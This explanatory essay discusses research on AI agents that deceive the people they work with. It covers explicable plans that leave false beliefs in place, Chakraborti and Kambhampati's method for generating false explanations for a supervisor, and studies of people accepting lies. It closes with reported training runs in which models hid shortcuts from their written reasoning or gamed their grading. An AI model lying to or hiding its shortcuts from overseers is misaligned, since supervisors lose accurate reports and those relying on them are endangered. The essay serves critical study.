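Sreedharan and colleagues point out that people can't tell from the behavior whether it is leading them to a true conclusion or a false one. The commander would reason the same way if the corridor had been open all along. So if a robot never surprises her, that is weak evidence that she understands it, particularly if it chooses its plans to avoid surprising her.

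Their formula for deception doesn't fully capture this. If the person isn't considering the true model, its probability is zero whatever the agent does. The detour and the corridor then get the same deception score, although only the detour gives the commander a reason to question her map. Telling the two apart also requires considering how likely she thinks it is that all her models are wrong.

Some evidence suggests that people do consider this possibility. In one of the 2020 user studies, people saw a robot in an office and had to guess whether it was fetching coffee, fetching mail, or doing something else. One group saw it take a strange path that ruled out the mail. A method that considers only the two named goals would treat this as strong evidence for coffee, but 27 of 30 people answered that the robot was fetching neither. When another group saw a more ordinary path to the coffee,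 28 of 31 guessed correctly.

The study suggests a problem for k-ambiguous plans, although it didn't test deception. These plans rely on the observer sticking to a fixed list of goals. Someone who watches a robot pick up blocks and put them down again for no apparent reason may decide that its goal isn't on her list. An explicable plan avoids that suspicion, so any false belief it supports is harder to notice.

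The researchers suggest that explicable plans of this kind could count as white lies, because they are meant to make the interaction easier and involve no malice. But if the commander keeps trusting the old map, she may send someone else down another corridor that is no longer passable.

Sreedharan and colleagues also describe a milder version, in which the agent considers only plans that are optimal in its own model and picks the one closest to what the person expects. The robot would take the detour, since that is its only optimal plan, and the commander would have a reason to ask about it. But if two routes were equally good, the robot would choose the one that fit her map. They consider even this a kind of lie, because the robot does not correct her mistake.

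## False explanations, and when their authors would allow them

A robot that clears rubble to keep to the expected route has still told the commander nothing false. In 2019, Chakraborti and Kambhampati wrote two papers about robots that do make false statements. *(How) Can AI Bots Lie?* gives a method for producing false explanations, and *(When) Can AI Bots Lie?* is about when people would accept them. According to the reference list in Kambhampati's *Challenges of Human-Aware AI Systems* (2019), the first paper appeared at a workshop on explainable planning at ICAPS, a planning conference. The second appeared at AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society.

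They suggest two reasons for wanting a robot to lie. A lie might help the team do its job, or it might be shorter and easier to accept than the truth. Kambhampati also gives the example of a personal assistant that tells its user white lies to get them to eat healthily.

### From explanation to persuasion

Chakraborti and Kambhampati start from model reconciliation but drop its rule that every correction must be true, so the robot can defend a good plan with false reasons. They then drop the requirement that the plan be good. The resulting process, which they call persuasion, ignores the robot's own model and looks for any changes to the person's mental model that make a given plan look optimal to her.

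### Two true corrections or one lie

In their example, a robot is searching a damaged building while a supervisor named Dave follows it from outside using the original blueprint. Dave asks for a photo of the swimming pool. The robot plans to go through the pump and fan room, although the blueprint shows more direct routes through a door in the engine room. Rubble blocks those routes, so the robot's plan is the best.

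| What the robot tells Dave | Changes to his model | Type |
|---|---|---|
| There is rubble here and here | 2 | Minimal explanation |
| There is no door between the engine room and the pool | 1 | Lie of omission |
| Rubble blocks that door | 1 | Lie of commission |
| There is a Wumpus in that area | 1 | Lie of commission |

(A Wumpus is a monster from an old computer game that AI textbooks often use.)

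One true correction isn't enough, because Dave would still see a better route past the other patch of rubble. The lies about the door rule out all the direct routes at once.

"Lie of omission" has an unusual meaning here. The robot denies the existence of a door that is in its own model, rather than just not mentioning it. In a lie of commission, the robot asserts something that its model does not contain, such as rubble in the doorway. The distinction depends partly on how the designer wrote the model. If the model lists doors, denying this one removes an entry, but if it lists solid walls, the same denial adds one.

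The true explanation has a weakness too. Later, Dave learns that a wall beside the pool has collapsed, and he asks why the robot didn't come in that way. The robot has to add that this area is also blocked. A different pair of true corrections would have prevented the question, but a method that only minimizes length does not favor that pair.

This situation also lets the robot lie by omission. Suppose Dave knows about the two patches of rubble and the collapsed wall, but not about the blockage behind it. The robot could make its plan look optimal again either by telling him about the blockage or by denying that the wall had collapsed. Chakraborti and Kambhampati expect their method to find such lies when, as here, the person knows enough to reject the original explanation but not enough to see why the plan is still right.

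The lie about the door gives Dave a new false belief. If a crew later cleared the rubble, he would still believe there was no way through from the engine room. Counting the changes to his model doesn't measure this harm.

### Why a lie can be shorter but harder to find

The search for a persuasive message covers the true corrections as well as the false ones, so the shortest persuasive message is never longer than the shortest true one and is sometimes shorter. But the planner has many more candidates to consider.

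Suppose the robot's model and Dave's each contain 20 features, such as the existence of a door, and differ in 4. To explain honestly, the robot only has to decide which of the 4 differences to correct, so it has 2^4, or 16, candidates to search. For lies of commission, Chakraborti and Kambhampati use the sum of the two models' sizes as the exponent, which gives 2^40, or about a trillion, candidates. They conclude that telling the truth is computationally much easier than thinking of possible lies.

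This probably overstates the protection. The formula counts shared features twice, and the two models in this example contain only 22 different features, which allow about 4 million combinations. More importantly, a planner that tries short messages first doesn't have to check them all. It would need at most 22 checks to find a one-change lie, which is not many more than the maximum of 10 it would need to find an honest explanation with two corrections (4 single corrections and 6 pairs).

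Lies of omission are the easiest to compute, because the planner only has to consider removing things from the person's model. Inventing a Wumpus is harder, since nothing like it appears in either model. For such lies, Chakraborti and Kambhampati suggest borrowing a method from programs that write stories, which use a database of related words to invent plausible new actions. Language models have since made it easy to produce plausible falsehoods.

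### What people said they would accept

For the AIES paper, Chakraborti and Kambhampati asked people recruited online to imagine a search for victims in a building after an earthquake. Of these, 49 judged a person misleading a human teammate, 50 judged a robot misleading a person, and 48 judged a person misleading a robot. All three groups rated, on a five-point scale, how far they agreed with statements that the behavior was fine because it helped the team or explained the plan more effectively.

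There were three scenarios:

- **A false report.** The teammate hears that an area has already been searched and is clear, and goes elsewhere.
- **A false explanation.** The teammate asks about a roundabout route and hears that a door is blocked, much as in the pool example.
- **A blocked path.** Nobody makes a false statement. The person or robot blocks the teammate's way, so that the teammate has to open a locked door that they need to get through themselves.

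People were divided over the false report, with few in between, and whether the teammate was likely to find out made little difference. They were more willing to accept the false explanation, especially when it was given to a robot, which about 60 percent approved of. If the teammate was likely to find out, that approval disappeared in the two groups where a person was misled, but not in the group where a robot was. About 60 percent also approved of blocking a robot's path.

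Across all the scenarios, opinion was again divided, and it was similar whether a person or a robot misled a human teammate. Only the group judging behavior toward a robot was clearly more favorable, and its answers are not evidence that people are equally comfortable with robots lying to them. ASU News' *When is it OK for AI to lie?* nevertheless summarized the results as showing that the public views AI lying for the greater good positively.

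In the same article, Kambhampati said the study gave a sense of when people are willing to be told white lies. But the participants either took the role of the person doing the misleading or judged a robot's behavior toward someone else. The statements they rated also mentioned the benefit of each deception but none of its possible harms, such as missing a victim in the area that nobody had searched.

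Participants also judged an explanation that was true but had played no part in choosing the route. The teammate is told that the two halves of the building are not connected in the upper part of the map. Only 15 percent of those judging a human pair objected, and support was even higher in the groups with a robot. People therefore seem fairly comfortable with explanations made up afterward, as long as they are accurate.

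### Whether people believe false explanations

The survey measured approval, and nobody in it was deceived. An experiment at MIT, reported in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), tested deception directly, using explanations written by a language model. The researchers asked 589 people to rate the truth of 20 statements on a scale from 1 to 5. After each rating, an AI system told them, sometimes wrongly, whether the statement was true or false, and they could revise their answer. Some people saw only this verdict, while others also saw a reason for it.

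The researchers had GPT-3, an early language model, write the reasons by completing sentences such as "This is false because". A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive explanation raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72.

Deceptive explanations also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did. The researchers had not registered that comparison in advance, and the difference may partly reflect how much room the ratings had to change. Someone who already suspects that a headline is false can't lower their rating much when an honest explanation confirms the suspicion.

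Explanations that didn't logically support their verdict were less convincing. But people who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not measurably less likely to be misled. The researchers had filtered the explanations for quality, and unfiltered ones might be less convincing. On the other hand, GPT-3 is far weaker than current models.

Masters, Gallagher and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explainable AI*, argue that research on which explanations people like is also a guide to deceiving them. This research has found, for example, that people prefer explanations that are selective, compare one option with another, and sound like conversation, and a deceiver can exploit each of these preferences.

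They tested this with 50 people, who chose a route on a map marked with travel times. An AI agent then recommended a route, usually a longer one, and people could change their choice. The researchers imagined a shop owner who pays for recommendations that send drivers past the shop.

| How the agent presented its recommendation | How often people changed their route |
|---|---|
| Long, truthful text with no useful information | More than 43% |
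| Comparison with slower routes only | More than 43% |
| General formulas about distance and speed | 15% |
| Flattery | 18% |
| Table of routes ranked by speed, with no explanation | 10.7% |

Of the 50 people, 44 changed their minds at least once, and 44 chose to have one of the agents in their car. Masters and colleagues designed the table of routes to follow their own guidelines, under which designers should give only relevant information, let people make their own comparisons, and avoid making the system seem like a friend, but the table still changed some minds. Choosing a longer route on a screen had no consequences for the participants, which may have made them easier to persuade.

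These results suggest that the method for lying in the pool example is more thorough than it needs to be. It looks for a false belief that would make the plan seem optimal even to someone who checks every alternative, but many people in the route study followed the recommendation even though they could see the faster times on the map. The long text was also entirely truthful, so a rule against false statements would not have excluded it.

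### Consent, trust and the example of medicine

Chakraborti and Kambhampati write that designers can either avoid deceptive behavior or get people to agree in advance that the agent may deceive them for the greater good. Designers who choose deception should also show that it has real benefits over a long relationship. The researchers consider this hard without a way to put a value on trust.

A single interaction is a poor test, as a made-up example shows. If a shorter, false explanation saves Dave 10 seconds on each of 100 missions, he gains about 17 minutes. If he then discovers one of the lies and spends 5 minutes checking each of the next 10 reports, he loses 50 minutes.

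Chakraborti and Kambhampati's comparison with medicine mostly supports caution. An ancient Greek text attributed to Hippocrates advises doctors to conceal most things from patients, and some later doctors agreed. The two researchers note that both doctors and patients now support this much less. When deception led to failed treatment, courts almost always ruled against the doctor for not obtaining proper consent. In a 2004 case, a surgeon lost for not mentioning a 1 to 2 percent risk of paralysis, and the patient didn't have to prove that she would have refused the operation.

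Placebos are the best medical argument for deception, because they can relieve symptoms. But they depend on the patient's trust in the doctor, which is likely to decline as people learn about the practice. A robot whose lies work only while people trust it would have the same problem. The cases also differ in that a doctor's authority over a patient is supposed to end when the patient recovers and becomes independent, while the relationship between a robot and its supervisor generally has no such intended end.

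It is also unclear what advance consent would cover. The researchers ask what a patient is consenting to if the doctor won't reveal the whole truth, and they are unsure whether people can consent to being deceived. Dave could perhaps agree to a general policy without hearing about each lie. But he would then know that "the door is blocked" might be false, so the message would be less likely to satisfy him. His agreement also wouldn't cover a rescue crew that relied on his map.

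Consent may not protect trust either. In the bottle game, some players agreed that the robot had played fair but trusted it less afterward.

Chakraborti and Kambhampati call for a "collective reckoning of the ethics of human-machine interactions" because they don't think better algorithms will settle these questions. Work on value alignment, which tries to give AI systems the right goals, mostly deals with goals that someone has specified badly or that a system has misunderstood. But even a robot with the right goal for its team might still achieve it best by lying. Sreedharan and colleagues are also unsure whether people want AI agents to tell white lies, and propose that designers aim for systems that benefit people and don't exploit people's mental models to cause harm.

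This seems right about the decision, but algorithms still matter for carrying it out. If people decide that a robot should never lie to its supervisor, the rule about true corrections prevents the lies in the pool example.

### Whether someone has to program the deception

Chakraborti and Kambhampati say that deceptive behavior in their framework has to be explicitly programmed. Kambhampati made the broader claim to ASU News that, because people build these systems, "we can control when they can and cannot fabricate".

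The claim holds for false statements by a planner of this kind, because someone has to remove the rule that corrections must be true before the planner can make them. But a footnote makes an exception for facts that the robot leaves out to keep an explanation short. Nobody programmed the robot to hide the collapsed wall from Dave. It didn't mention the wall because its plan looked optimal without that information, and Dave went on making decisions with a partly wrong map.

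In one version of the method, the robot also asks the person questions to find out what they don't know. If Dave has never heard of a passage, the robot doesn't need to explain why it isn't using that passage. The researchers call this worrisome but legitimate by the usual standards for explanations. As with the explicable plans discussed earlier, a robot can leave a false belief in place without saying anything.

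The claim is harder to apply to systems that learn their behavior. Anca Dragan, who had earlier worked on deceptive robot motion, describes such a case at Google in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). During a training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a language model's written reasoning. The share of its shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

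*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report about a small run that had a penalty on the model's reasoning and was not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26 percent, while words associated with shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent in its reasoning. In a comparable run without the penalty, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop.

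This mechanism differs from the one in the pool example, where the planner works out what Dave will believe and chooses a statement to change it. In Google's run, training made the model less likely to write about shortcuts, which could happen without the model estimating what a reader would conclude. The result shows that training can make a system's account of its behavior less complete when nobody set out to do that, but it does not by itself show an intent to deceive.

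*Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) compares two ways of improving a language model's scores: automatically rewriting its instructions, and changing the model itself through reinforcement learning. Both can lead a model to game its grading. Among models that often did so, the rewritten instructions usually described the trick in detail, while the trick appeared less consistently, and generally only in passing, in the reasoning of models trained by reinforcement learning. A supervisor could find the trick in the rewritten instructions before using the model, but would have to look for it in the behavior of the trained models.
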